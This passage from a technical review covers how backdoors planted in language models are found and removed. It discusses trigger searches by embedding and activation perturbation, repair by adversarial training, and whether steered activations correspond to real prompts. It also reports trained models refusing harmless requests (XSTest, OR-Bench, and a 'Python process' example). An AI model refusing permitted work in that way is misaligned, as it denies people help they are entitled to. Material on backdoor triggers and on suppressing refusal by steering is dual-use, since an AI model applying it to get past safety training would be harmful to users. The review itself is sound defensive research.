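Proxy triggers could fail because they are the wrong strings, or because this kind of training is too weak even with the right string. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* offers some evidence from two newer models of about 4 billion parameters, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. One of its baselines inserts the exact planted trigger into ordinary instructions and trains the model to answer them normally. After this training, the trigger still worked on about 29% of test prompts in Gemma and 30% in Qwen, averaged over six backdoors.

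Those averages combine two very different results. For the four backdoors that produce a fixed insult or a fixed refusal, training with the exact trigger reduced the trigger's success rate to 1% or less in both models. For the two that insert a secret key into code the model writes, the trigger still worked on 84% to 92% of prompts. The training data consisted of general instructions, so the models presumably learned to ignore the trigger in ordinary requests but not in coding ones.

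A defender with the right string can therefore still fail to remove the backdoor by training on the wrong kind of prompt. This is unlikely to explain the failure on the competition models, because the preference data of Sheshadri and colleagues included the relevant kind of prompt. Wrong strings are a more plausible explanation, although the comparison involves different models and different ways of planting a backdoor.

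### Compute in training against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues don't compare the compute needed for their backdoor repairs with that needed for a token search. They report only that each training run took less than 12 hours and that almost all the experiments, including those on backdoors, used a single GPU. Zeng's group reports a much shorter time, about six minutes, so perturbation methods can differ greatly in running time.

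A direct comparison of compute exists for a different task, making Llama-2-7B-Chat resist jailbreaks. The token-search method, R2D2, trains a model against suffixes found with GCG, and it took 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as ordinary refusal training. A method that perturbed both the token embeddings and the activations took 9 times as many as ordinary refusal training, or about 730 times fewer than R2D2. It matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and general ability.

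The saving in GPU hours was about 36-fold. The two ratios differ because counting passes ignores that a GPU can process many of GCG's candidate strings in parallel and that testing a candidate needs no backward pass. The 36-fold figure is the better guide to the GPU time a defender would need, but neither ratio applies directly to backdoors, because training against jailbreaks requires resistance to many different suffixes, while repairing a backdoor may need only one good substitute for the trigger.

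### When perturbations strengthen the backdoor

A few months earlier, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) had tested perturbations on planted backdoors in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, with less consistent results. They planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using only 25 poisoned examples for each. Each backdoor had a keyword as its trigger and a nonsensical string as its output. They then trained the model on 10,000 clean examples while perturbing its token embeddings, perturbing its layer 4 activations, or adding random noise to those activations.

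This experiment compares perturbing embeddings with perturbing activations. It involves no token search, although its embedding method is called "adversarial training", a term that often means training against text. For the same eight backdoors, perturbing activations gave a better balance between forgetting the backdoors and keeping ordinary performance with one clean dataset, while perturbing embeddings did so with another. Casper and colleagues measured how likely the model was to produce each backdoor's output, so their results don't translate into attack success rates.

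Some runs with each of the three perturbations made the backdoors stronger. A defender would have trouble noticing this, because the obvious check is to try the planted trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

The search here was untargeted, whereas the two later methods aim at a description of the unwanted behaviour, which may be why they were more reliable. None of these studies compared targeted and untargeted searches on the same backdoors, so that explanation is untested. Casper and colleagues also found that perturbing activations was less predictable than perturbing embeddings and took more effort to configure. Reported running times usually leave out that effort. Even so, a defender could try 20 settings at six minutes each in two hours, much less time than the longest GCG run took.

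### Independent tests from 2026

The favourable results so far come from the people who developed the methods. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*. They planted an ordinary fine-tuning backdoor in Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from Alibaba, and applied the repair of Zeng and colleagues, mostly with the released settings. The repair reduced the trigger's success rate from 99.0% to 58.7%. Plain realignment, which trains the model on more examples of safe behaviour, reduced it to 1.4%.

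Zhang and colleagues had no obvious reason to make the repair fail here. They were promoting a new attack and had a reason to make defences look weak against it, but this result concerns an older kind of backdoor, which they argue defences can remove. More likely, the settings chosen for Llama-2 and Mistral don't suit Qwen3.5. The best layer varied among the eight original models, and someone who retuned it might do much better. A real defender, though, would have no planted trigger to tune with and might well use the released settings too.

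The success of plain realignment suggests that some fine-tuning backdoors are so easy to remove that a low attack success rate after a repair is weak evidence that the repair's trigger search helped. The competition models, whose backdoors came from poisoned human feedback, were harder to repair, and preference training alone left most of them dangerous. A convincing comparison therefore needs to test both searches on every model, with plain realignment as a baseline.

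*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* tests CROW, a related repair method from 2025 that trains a model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer and needs no trigger. Its results also varied widely between models. Averaged over the same six backdoors, it reduced the success rate to 5% in Gemma-3-4B but only to 63% in Qwen3-4B.

Nobody appears to have independently repeated the backdoor experiment of Sheshadri and colleagues, or to have rerun the comparison between GCG and perturbations on a newer model, so the direct evidence on computation and backdoor removal still comes from 2024 work on 7-billion-parameter models. Perturbations should still need less computation than GCG on larger models, because GCG has to test hundreds of candidates at each step whatever the model's size. It is much less certain that the repairs would work as well on larger models, because they already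 work unevenly on small ones.

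## Whether a found perturbation corresponds to any real input

Attackers normally send text, so a defender who has found a working vector also needs to know whether any text has the same effect before concluding that an attacker could exploit the model. A perturbation can put the model into a state that no prompt produces, and the defender may learn nothing about a trigger from such a state.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue that activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, almost always produces activations that no prompt can produce. The map from prompts to activations is therefore non-surjective, meaning that it doesn't reach every point in activation space.

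### The argument, premise by premise

Prompts are countable because each one is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary. At a given layer and position, each prompt produces one activation, so the activations that prompts can produce are also countable, and almost all points in activation space correspond to no prompt. This is true even at limited precision. A Llama-2 activation has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can take about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ combinations of values, while there are only about 10⁴⁵⁰ prompts of up to 100 tokens.

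The next premise is that two different prompts almost surely have different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved in 2025. For a given pair of prompts with activations r and r′, consider the squared distance between them as a function of the weights θ:

$$
h(\theta) = \lVert r'(\theta) - r(\theta) \rVert^2 .
$$

The function h is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near any point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw lands on with probability zero. Some setting of the weights separates the two prompts, so h isn't zero everywhere, and randomly initialised weights keep the prompts apart with probability 1. This remains true after a finite number of training steps. "Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial weights, not to the choice of prompts.

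Mishra and colleagues then add a steering vector v to one of the prompts. In simplified form, the function becomes

$$
g(\theta, v) = \lVert r'(\theta) - r(\theta) - v \rVert^2 .
$$

When v is zero, g equals h, so g isn't zero everywhere either, and a match again has probability zero. There are only countably many prompts to compare, so these probabilities add up to zero.

That proves the theorem for a random vector. The vectors people use for steering are usually the difference between the average activations of two contrasting sets of prompts. Another theorem shows that with these vectors, too, the steered activation almost surely equals no prompt's activation. The last theorem covers an adversarial vector, chosen to force a match with another prompt at one position, and shows that the match almost surely breaks at the next position.

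The theorem for differences of means assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. As written, this assumption fails for most chat models, because their prompts all begin with the same formatting marker. The proof probably doesn't need the assumption in this case, because a marker that both sets share tends to cancel in the subtraction.

### Optimised vectors at a few positions

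Mishra and colleagues add the same vector at every position. A trigger search finds its perturbation by gradient descent and usually perturbs only a few positions. Neither difference makes an exact match with a real input more likely.

Zeng and colleagues perturb the last five positions of layer 9, so every earlier position keeps the activation of the original prompt. Only the original text produces those activations. An exactly matching prompt would therefore need to be the same length as the original and could differ from it only in the last five tokens. Adding "SUDO" makes the request longer, so the result can't be an exact match, however well δ imitates the effect of "SUDO".

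The published theorems don't cover vectors found by optimisation, but the proof seems to extend to simple cases. If plain gradient descent starts at zero and takes a fixed number of steps, δ is a real-analytic function of the weights. If the output matrix, which turns the final activation into token probabilities, is all zeros, then every token is equally likely whatever δ is, so the gradient is zero and δ stays at zero. With those weights, g is the squared distance between two different prompts' activations, so it isn't zero everywhere and the rest of the proof still holds. This sketch requires an output matrix separate from the embedding table. It fails for signed-gradient steps and for a hard norm bound, because those operations aren't analytic.

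The larger problem with exact equality is that even a perturbation computed from the true trigger fails the test. Suppose a defender knew the trigger, averaged the activations of many prompts with and without it, and added the difference to the activations of a new prompt. Because the added vector is a difference of means, almost surely no prompt produces the resulting activations. The theorems therefore can't be used to tell whether a perturbation search has found the backdoor.

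### Inversion and many-shot prompts

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts on three small chat models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They used one steering vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

The first method was SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the given activation, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered every prompt from ordinary activations, with a distance of about zero to the correct token's activation. It failed at the first token for every prompt and model when given steered activations. Even the closest token's activation was far from the steered one, although the paper shows these distances only in plots. A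 version of the Llama model with 4-bit weights behaved the same way, which is reassuring because the theorems assume unlimited precision.

The failure at the first token is unsurprising. At that position the model has read only one token, so there are only as many possible activations as there are vocabulary items, and a shifted activation was almost certain to match none of them. More interestingly, taking the nearest token at each position anyway usually recovered the original prompt, even with stronger steering, and the model responded to that prompt as it would without steering.

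SipIt only considers prompts of the original length, so the other experiment allowed longer ones. It put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request, a known way to jailbreak a model. If this worked like steering, the activations on the test request should have moved towards the steered ones. In the Llama model, they were closest with no examples and moved further away as more were added, even though the model often stopped refusing with 32 or 64 examples. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly.

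This shows that prompts and steering can produce similar behaviour through different activations, but it is weaker evidence that no prompt comes close to the steered activation. Thousands of extra tokens change activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, and the distance includes all of those changes. A prompt could move the model a long way in the steering direction and still end up further from the steered activation overall. Also, no one chose the examples to bring the activations closer.

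### Exact, near and behavioural matches

"Corresponds to a real input" can mean at least three things, and the evidence differs for each.

| Match | What a real prompt would have to do | What the evidence shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Produce the same activations as the perturbed prompt | Almost surely impossible |
| Near | Produce activations close enough that the later layers treat them alike | Plausible for a real trigger, but little tested |
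| Behavioural | Make the model give the same kind of answer | Often possible, by quite different means |

If a prompt's activations are close enough to the steered ones, the model is guaranteed to behave similarly, because a small enough change in the input to the later layers makes only a small change in their output. But similar behaviour doesn't guarantee that the activations are close. In another test, Mishra and colleagues put the steered answer into the prompt and told the Llama model to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

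For trigger inversion the near match matters most, and Mishra and colleagues leave it to future work. The best evidence in its favour is still the plots of Zeng and colleagues, in which real triggers shift the activations of different prompts in a fairly consistent direction. Write the shift for prompt x as

$$
h(x + T) - h(x) = m + e(x),
$$

where m is the average shift over all prompts and e(x) is what is peculiar to this one. Adding δ = m to the prompt without the trigger lands exactly ‖e(x)‖ away from the activation of the prompt with it. If m were 10 units long and e(x) typically 3, the perturbation would cover most of the distance to a real input.

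But those plots show the shift that the trigger causes, not the vector that the search finds, which need not reproduce all of m. The search's loss depends only on the unwanted answer. Part of m probably records that the prompt contains the word "SUDO", and if that part doesn't affect the answer, the gradient won't move the search toward it. The vector could then imitate the trigger's effect well but lack the information that would identify the trigger.

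Straight-line distance can also be a poor guide to whether an activation is natural. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The activations for the seven possible answers lie around a loop. Moving an activation along the loop from Tuesday to Friday made the model's answer pass through the days in between. Moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint on some tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any answer of the right type. Both ends of the line were averages of real activations, but the middle wasn't like any of them. A perturbation that covers half of a trigger's shift could likewise produce an activation unlike any real one. The analogy may be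 limited, though, because days of the week have a natural order and the presence of a trigger doesn't.

### Turning the vector back into text

If δ acts on token embeddings, the obvious way to get text from it is projection, which replaces each perturbed embedding with the nearest token embedding. This always returns some text, because every vector has a nearest token, but the text may have little relation to the perturbation's effect on the model.

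The first clear demonstration came from Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*. They trained continuous prompts, which are sequences of freely adjustable embeddings, to make GPT-2 Large classify text. They also pulled each continuous prompt p towards a sentence of their choice by minimising

$$
\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - E(\text{sentence})\rVert^2}{L},
$$

where ℓ is the classification loss, E looks up token embeddings, L is the prompt's length and γ = 0.01. They tried 62 sentences, including instructions for other tasks and random text from the web. On four of the five datasets, projection returned the chosen sentence almost perfectly (an overlap of at least 94%), and accuracy was at most about 2% below that of an unconstrained prompt. On the fifth, the overlap was 86%. A prompt that classifies film reviews accurately could therefore project to an instruction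 to do something else entirely.

Khashabi and colleagues produced these mismatches deliberately, so an ordinary search may not produce misleading sentences. Still, their result means that a readable projection is no evidence of having found the trigger. The effect was stronger in larger models and for longer prompts. With only four tokens, it was hard to get the chosen text without losing accuracy.

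Later work has found other ways that projection fails. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimised a single embedding that traps a model in endless reasoning, but the attack failed when they replaced the embedding with its nearest token. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, found that small embedding perturbations on Llama 3.2 3B always projected back to the original tokens. Mishra and colleagues put 1 to 15 continuous tokens in front of a prompt, but neither these nor their projections reproduced the steered answers.

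The deadlock experiment gives some idea of why projection fails. The search converged even when the experimenters added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 during training. The numbers in the model's embedding table have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the noise was about ten times as long as a typical token embedding. The resulting vectors still failed after projection. Random noise spreads over thousands of directions and barely affects the few that matter, whereas projection can remove exactly those. The search also had no norm bound, so the vector may have withstood the noise by growing much longer than any token embedding, which would have moved it further from all of them. Projecting every 300 steps during the search didn't help either. The loss jumped each time, and the jumps didn't get smaller.

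Small perturbations stay so close to the original embeddings that projecting them back to tokens removes them. A defender who uses a tight norm bound to keep δ realistic may therefore recover only the original prompt.

A middle layer has no embedding table to project activations onto, so the defender would have to run the model on candidate tokens and compare the results, as SipIt does.

A backdoor planted by editing the embedding table has an exact token match by construction. After projection failed, Zhang and colleagues made their optimised deadlock vector the new embedding of the token "!!!!!", so that typing the token produces exactly that vector. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that the weights come from random initialisation and ordinary training. If a search on the edited model landed near the planted vector, projection would return the trigger. But the search could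 easily land elsewhere, since two runs with different random seeds produced different vectors that both worked.

### What a successful perturbation proves

The deadlock vector also worked on the reasoning model before anyone had planted it. On 50 school mathematics problems, the unmodified model hit its 4,000-token limit 2% of the time without the vector and 100% of the time with the vector in front. A defender who found this vector by searching a suspicious model might well conclude that someone had planted it.

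Refusal is just as easy to switch off. Mishra and colleagues steered six ordinary chat models on 572 harmful requests, and 98% to 100% of the answers contained no typical refusal phrase. This measure is crude because it also counts a nonsensical answer as a success. But the result agrees with that of Xhonneux and colleagues, whose unbounded search succeeded on every model they tried.

A successful perturbation proves that some internal state leads to the unwanted behaviour. It doesn't prove that text can produce that state, or that anyone trained the model to enter it. One comparison separates the first two claims. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8% of the harmful requests normally, with 92.8% when its answer had to begin with "Here", and with 99.0% under steering. After latent adversarial training, a version of the same model complied with none of them in the first two conditions but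 still with 91.0% under steering. The steering result alone would suggest that the two models are about equally easy to jailbreak, which is wrong for this attack. (Forcing the first word requires more control than many chat services give their users, so it isn't quite an attack by prompt.)

A failed search would in principle be more informative than a successful one. If no vector added to the token embeddings at the trigger's positions works, even without a norm bound, then no string of that length works there either. In practice, a search can fail because the optimiser got stuck, and the unbounded searches above succeeded even on models with no known backdoor, so a defender will rarely see a convincing failure.

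Output that the defender didn't ask for is better evidence. Suppose the loss rewards only the word "Sure", but the perturbed model answers every request with the same unfamiliar web link. The link probably came from the weights, since the loss didn't specify it. If the defender had written the link into the loss, it would be much weaker evidence, because the 20,480 numbers in a five-position perturbation can easily encode a short text on their own.

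### A test based on the shortest perturbation

Since some perturbation can change almost any model's output, the length of the perturbation required may be the useful measurement. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to image classifiers. When an attacker makes a trigger send every image to one class, that class's boundary tends to move closer to the clean images, so a shorter perturbation should be enough to move them across it.

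They work at the last layer before the classification, where an image i has the activation hᵢ and each class j has a weight vector wⱼ. For each class k, they find the shortest vector s that sends all the clean images to k at once:

$$
\min_{s}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s\rVert^2
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
(w_k - w_j)\cdot(h_i + s) \ge 0
\ \text{ for every image } i \text{ and class } j \ne k .
$$

(This leaves out a constant for each class.) The problem is convex, so the solver finds the global minimum, whereas a search through a whole language model can get stuck in a local one. Suppose only one constraint matters, wₖ − wⱼ is (3, 4), and the hardest image falls short by 5. The shortest solution is then s = (0.6, 0.8), with length 1. If the hardest image for another class falls short by 20 along an equally long weight difference, that class needs a vector of length 4. The test flags the class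 whose vector is unusually short compared with the others.

In this setting, the found vector also resembles the shift that the real trigger causes. Iwahana and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They plotted the shortest vector for the poisoned class against the trigger's shift, neuron by neuron, and found that the two were strongly correlated. The evidence on language models lacks a near match of this kind.

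The test doesn't transfer directly to a chatbot, which has no fixed list of classes to compare. A defender could measure the shortest perturbation for several behaviours, such as answering harmful requests and writing insecure code, but some behaviours may be easier to induce than others even in a clean model. Comparing the same behaviour across models makes more sense. In the image test, the perturbation s also has to work on every clean image, so one odd image can make it much longer. A version for language models might do better to require success on, say, 90% of prompts.

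### Checks on a found perturbation

A defender can start by comparing δ with the natural variation in the model's activations. Plain length, like a single norm bound, treats all directions alike. If Σ is the covariance matrix of ordinary activations at the same layer and position, a better measure is

$$
D(\delta) = \sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta},
$$

which counts each direction in units of its usual variation. If activations followed a normal distribution, two unrelated prompts would typically be about √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 91 apart on this scale. A δ with a value of 500 would take the model far outside its usual range. That isn't proof that δ is artificial, because the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, and a real trigger may push activations somewhere unusual as well. A low value isn't proof that δ is natural either, as the gap between Tuesday and Friday shows.

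Projection is worth trying despite its poor record, since it takes almost no compute for embeddings. The projected text should be judged by whether it works when submitted as a prompt, not by whether it looks meaningful. If it works on new prompts, the defender has a string to investigate, though it may be an alternative trigger or an ordinary jailbreak. If it doesn't work, the defender has learned very little.

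The most useful check is to run the same search on clean models, with the same layer, positions, prompts and number of steps, and record how long δ must be to reach a given attack success rate. Suppose the suspect model needs a length of 2 and three clean models need 6, 7 and 8. If the suspect were a clean model like the others, it would still have a one in four chance of needing the shortest δ. With n clean models the chance is 1/(n + 1), so reducing it to 5% takes 19 clean models. The size of the gap is also some evidence, but a few clean models give a poor estimate of how much clean models normally vary. The clean models also need safety training similar to the suspect's, because a shorter δ will work on a model that barely refuses to begin with.

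In a laboratory test, an experimenter who planted the trigger can compare δ directly with the trigger's average shift m, using the cosine of the angle between them. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a value of 0.3 would be far above chance, although only 9% of δ's squared length would lie along m. Random directions are also too easy a baseline, because any vector that suppresses refusal might partly resemble a trigger that does the same. A fairer baseline is the cosine between m and a vector that the same search finds on a clean copy of the model. If that cosine is also 0.3, the search has found a general way to suppress refusal and nothing specific to the backdoor.

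## How training against perturbations can change too much of the model

A vector that merely suppresses refusal is poor evidence of a backdoor, and training the model to refuse despite it can cause over-refusal and sometimes a loss of ability. If the vector resembles the state the model is in whenever it complies with a request, the model learns to refuse in that state, even when the request is harmless.

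### A vector that overlaps with harmless requests

Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first, a, measures how dangerous the topic looks, and the second, c, how ready the model is to help. Only the planted trigger changes the third, t. The model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), where

$$
r = 2a - 2c - 2t .
$$

A harmful request gives (2, 0, 0), so r = 4 and the model refuses 98% of the time. A question about knitting gives (0, 2, 0). "How do I kill a Python process?" gives (1, 3, 0), because it contains an alarming word but is plainly a request for computer help. For both harmless questions, r = −4 and the model refuses 2% of the time.

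The planted trigger adds (0, 0, 4) to the harmful request, which lowers r to −4. A search could find either that trigger vector or (0, 4, 0), a compliance vector of the same length that gives the same r and therefore the same loss.

The defender then trains the model until it refuses the perturbed harmful request 98% of the time. Gradient descent on one example changes the three weights in proportion to the activation. With the compliance vector, the activation is (2, 4, 0), so the weights change from (2, −2, −2) to (2.8, −0.4, −2). The table shows how often the model refuses each request.

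| Request | Before | Trained against the compliance vector | The same, with the knitting question in the training data | Trained against the trigger vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, no trigger | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Harmful, with trigger | 2% | 8% | 98% | 98% |
| Knitting | 2% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| Python process | 2% | 83% | 50% | 4% |

Training against the compliance vector alone makes the model refuse most questions like the Python one and leaves the backdoor almost intact. When the knitting question and its normal answer are added to the training, the model answers knitting questions again, and the trigger stops working because the model now reacts three times as strongly to danger. But the model still refuses the Python question half the time, so a defender who tested only the trigger and ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that the fix was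 complete.

In real models, even the planted trigger's own shift probably contains some general compliance. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted pairs of jailbreak backdoors in the same model and compared the average shift that each trigger caused. From the middle layers onward, the shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 when both triggers were of the same type, such as two inserted strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 when one was an inserted string and the other a writing style or a sentence structure. They point out that some of this similarity may exist only because both triggers lead to similar answers. They also didn't compare the shifts with activations from harmless requests, so the overlap in the example is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

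Refusal training can make models refuse too broadly even without perturbations. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that models learn to refuse in response to both the harmful and the harmless features of harmful training prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues found a case of this in a Zephyr-7B model trained against GCG suffixes. It refused both "Tell me how to build a bomb" and "Tell me a story", but answered both when the request began with "Could you please". The model had apparently learned to refuse commands, because most of the harmful training requests were phrased as commands.

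### Evidence from backdoor removal

The weight update in the repair of Zeng and colleagues minimises

$$
-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i^{s}\mid x_i,\delta)\;-\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(y_j\mid x_j).
$$

The first term trains the model to refuse harmful requests with δ added. The second trains it to answer ordinary prompts normally without δ. Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of the second term on the Llama-2 model with the 12-token trigger at the end. Without ordinary examples, the model's helpfulness on MT-Bench collapsed during the repair. It needed a pool of about 50 ordinary examples to stay helpful, and the main experiments used 300. The ratio of ordinary to harmful examples mattered little as long as it wasn't zero.

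A defender who knows to include 50 such examples can easily collect them. But a low MT-Bench score could mean that the model refuses everything or that it writes nonsense, so the collapse alone doesn't show that over-refusal was the cause. A stable score also doesn't show that 50 examples prevent the subtler damage in the Python example.

The most favourable result comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, whose backdoor repairs usually lowered MMLU by less than one percentage point. That figure excludes any damage that preference training alone did to the original model. They also mixed in ordinary training on examples of helpful answers, which probably limited the damage. The average reward without the trigger, their other check, barely changed for most models. However, the reward measures safety, and a polite refusal of a harmless question is safe, so this check could easily miss over-refusal.

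*BackFlush* (2026) reports less favourable results for Zeng's repair. Its tables list 89% to 91% accuracy on clean inputs for three repaired models, compared with about 99% for several other defences. These figures need some caution because the paper's text gives about 80% for the same method, and because they come from developers promoting a competing defence.

Some backdoors make the model refuse when it should help, and training it to refuse may reinforce the behaviour the attacker planted. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that Zeng's repair gave very uneven results on backdoors of this kind. In Qwen-4B it reduced the backdoor's success rate by 39 percentage points on one set of harmful requests and 53 on another. A model should normally refuse such requests, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was a real improvement.

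Removing a refusal backdoor can also make a model refuse too little. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, the defence that best suppressed such a backdoor cut its success rate to 0.5% but made the model much more willing to comply with harmful requests. The paper's own method left success rates of 6.5% and 15.5% in its two models. Removal is difficult because the backdoor's direction largely coincides with the direction for ordinary refusal.

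Neither Zeng's nor Sheshadri's group measured how often their repaired models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The evidence on such refusals comes from training against jailbreaks.

### Evidence from jailbreak training

XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests designed to expose over-refusal. *MIXAT* (2025) reports the percentage that a model doesn't refuse, so higher is better. The paper tests several earlier defences on Zephyr-7B, along with a defence that trains on persuasive rewordings of harmful requests. The last column gives the percentage of 40 harmful prompts for which at least one attack succeeded.

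| What the model was trained against | XSTest | ARC-Easy | MMLU | MT-Bench | Broken by at least one attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 98.8 | 81.0 | 56.2 | 61.4 | 100 |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 33.6 | 80.1 | 56.1 | 50.2 | 77.5 |
| Persuasive rewordings | 94.0 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 54.1 | 77.5 |
| Embedding perturbations | 50.8 | 78.2 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 70.0 |
| Activation perturbations, with ordinary fine-tuning | 38.4 | 31.7 | 22.9 | 54.4 | 52.5 |
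| Activation perturbations, with a KL penalty | 93.2 | 50.3 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 97.5 |

Training against embedding perturbations made the model refuse 123 of the 250 harmless requests, up from 3. Training against activation perturbations with ordinary fine-tuning made it refuse 154. A KL penalty, which keeps the model's predictions close to the original's, almost eliminated over-refusal, but attacks still succeeded on 39 of 40 harmful prompts.

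The model trained against GCG suffixes, which are actual text, has the worst XSTest score, so training against real strings can cause over-refusal just as training against perturbations can. The model trained on persuasive rewordings refused few harmless requests, but attacks broke it as often as they broke the GCG-trained model. No method in the table combines a high XSTest score with strong protection.

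The two rows for activation perturbations probably understate what the method can do. *MIXAT* trained those models with the published code and reports that the settings were hard to tune. It also tested a Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri's group had released. At least one attack worked on 40% of prompts for the released model, compared with 67.5% for *MIXAT*'s own copy. But the released model scored 63.6 on XSTest, compared with 98.0 for the model without this training.

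Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-3 models complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful prompts used in training. The released model also answered all 40 questions on another simple test in *MIXAT*, so the XSTest result is probably due more to harder questions than to a worse model. A compliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the requests.

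*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) also reports substantial losses. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B scored 75.4% before training, 67.7% after training against embedding perturbations and 45.8% after latent adversarial training. For Llama-2-7B, latent adversarial training cut the GSM8K score from 24.4% to 7.7% and a measure of normal behaviour on clean prompts from 78% to 13%. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that their version of Llama-2 complied with 96% of harmless requests, so the size of the loss depends on the test, the trained copy or both.

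Their own method also perturbs activations, but it trains the model to respond correctly to 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", instead of training it to refuse harmful requests. Llama-3 kept a GSM8K score of 73.7% and still resisted most attacks, which suggests that the behaviour being trained matters more than the use of perturbations. The method protected Llama-2 much less, with GCG still succeeding 34% of the time, compared with 40% before training.

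Llama-3 did well on mathematics after training with the personality method, but the method did not solve over-refusal. On a set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests from OR-Bench, the model trained this way refused 97.3%, against 99.6% with latent adversarial training. Le and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but both rates are terrible. They give no rate for the model before either kind of training, so it isn't clear how much either contributed.

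These results don't transfer directly to backdoor repair. Jailbreak training has to protect against many different attacks, so it may change the model more than removing one backdoor requires. But a universal perturbation has to make the model comply with many unrelated harmful requests, so it may be more likely than a vector fitted to one prompt to represent compliance in general. Only an XSTest-style test of repaired backdoored models would show which effect is larger.

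### Why MT-Bench alone is a weak check

In MT-Bench, a model answers ordinary questions and another language model grades the answers. Few of those questions resemble harmful requests, so a model can refuse every question like the Python one without losing many points. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark mostly measures style and may miss changes in reasoning.

A model can lose a lot of mathematical ability with little change in its MT-Bench score. In Le's jailbreak experiments, latent adversarial training lowered Llama-3's MT-Bench score only from 0.794 to 0.763, but its GSM8K score fell by almost 30 percentage points. The model trained on personality statements kept nearly all of its mathematical ability but scored lower on MT-Bench, at 0.734, so anyone choosing between the two by MT-Bench would pick the one that had become much worse at mathematics.

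The Zephyr-7B results are even odder. With ordinary fine-tuning, activation perturbations reduced the MMLU score to 22.9%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions, but MT-Bench fell only from 61.4 to 54.4. With the KL penalty, MT-Bench rose slightly, while the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell by 31 points.

Zeng's procedure also stops once the MT-Bench score looks stable, so a good final score is partly a result of that stopping rule. MT-Bench is still useful as a first check because it does show a complete collapse, as it did when Zeng's group left out the ordinary examples.

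### Controls during training

Most ways of limiting the damage also risk leaving the backdoor in place. The right balance is hard to find without knowing the planted trigger, so these settings too are best tuned on a similar model with a known backdoor.

Limiting the norm of a perturbation makes it less able to push a harmful request into the region where the model answers everything. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven copies of Gemma 2B with different norm limits and penalty strengths. Training with larger perturbations gave more protection against GCG but lowered MMLU scores, and at the extreme it produced a robust model with no useful ability left. These were jailbreak experiments, so they show the direction of the trade-off but not which limit would suit a backdoor.

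The choice of layer probably affects how general the vector is, but the backdoor evidence can't show by how much. When Zeng and colleagues compared layers, they recorded how quickly the trigger stopped working, not how helpful each repaired model was. A defender comparing layers should measure both, because perturbing the layer that removes a backdoor fastest may also do the most damage to the model's other behavior.

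Ordinary-task examples protect the model's behavior on the kinds of requests they contain, so they should include normal conversation, harmless commands, and harmless questions that contain alarming words. In the three-number example, adding the Python question to the training data would directly address the failure that the knitting question did not fix. Xue and colleagues similarly propose choosing training data with the features that set off refusals in mind.

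The defender could also train the model to answer harmless requests normally when δ is added to them. Zeng's objective adds δ only to harmful requests, so it doesn't penalize the model for refusing harmless requests when δ is present. This change seems worth testing, since a repaired model should answer harmless requests whether or not the trigger is present.

**KL penalty.** This penalty compares the trained model's predictions on ordinary prompts with those of a frozen copy. One common form adds

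$$
\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{y}p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_j)\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_j)}{p_\theta(y\mid x_j)}
$$

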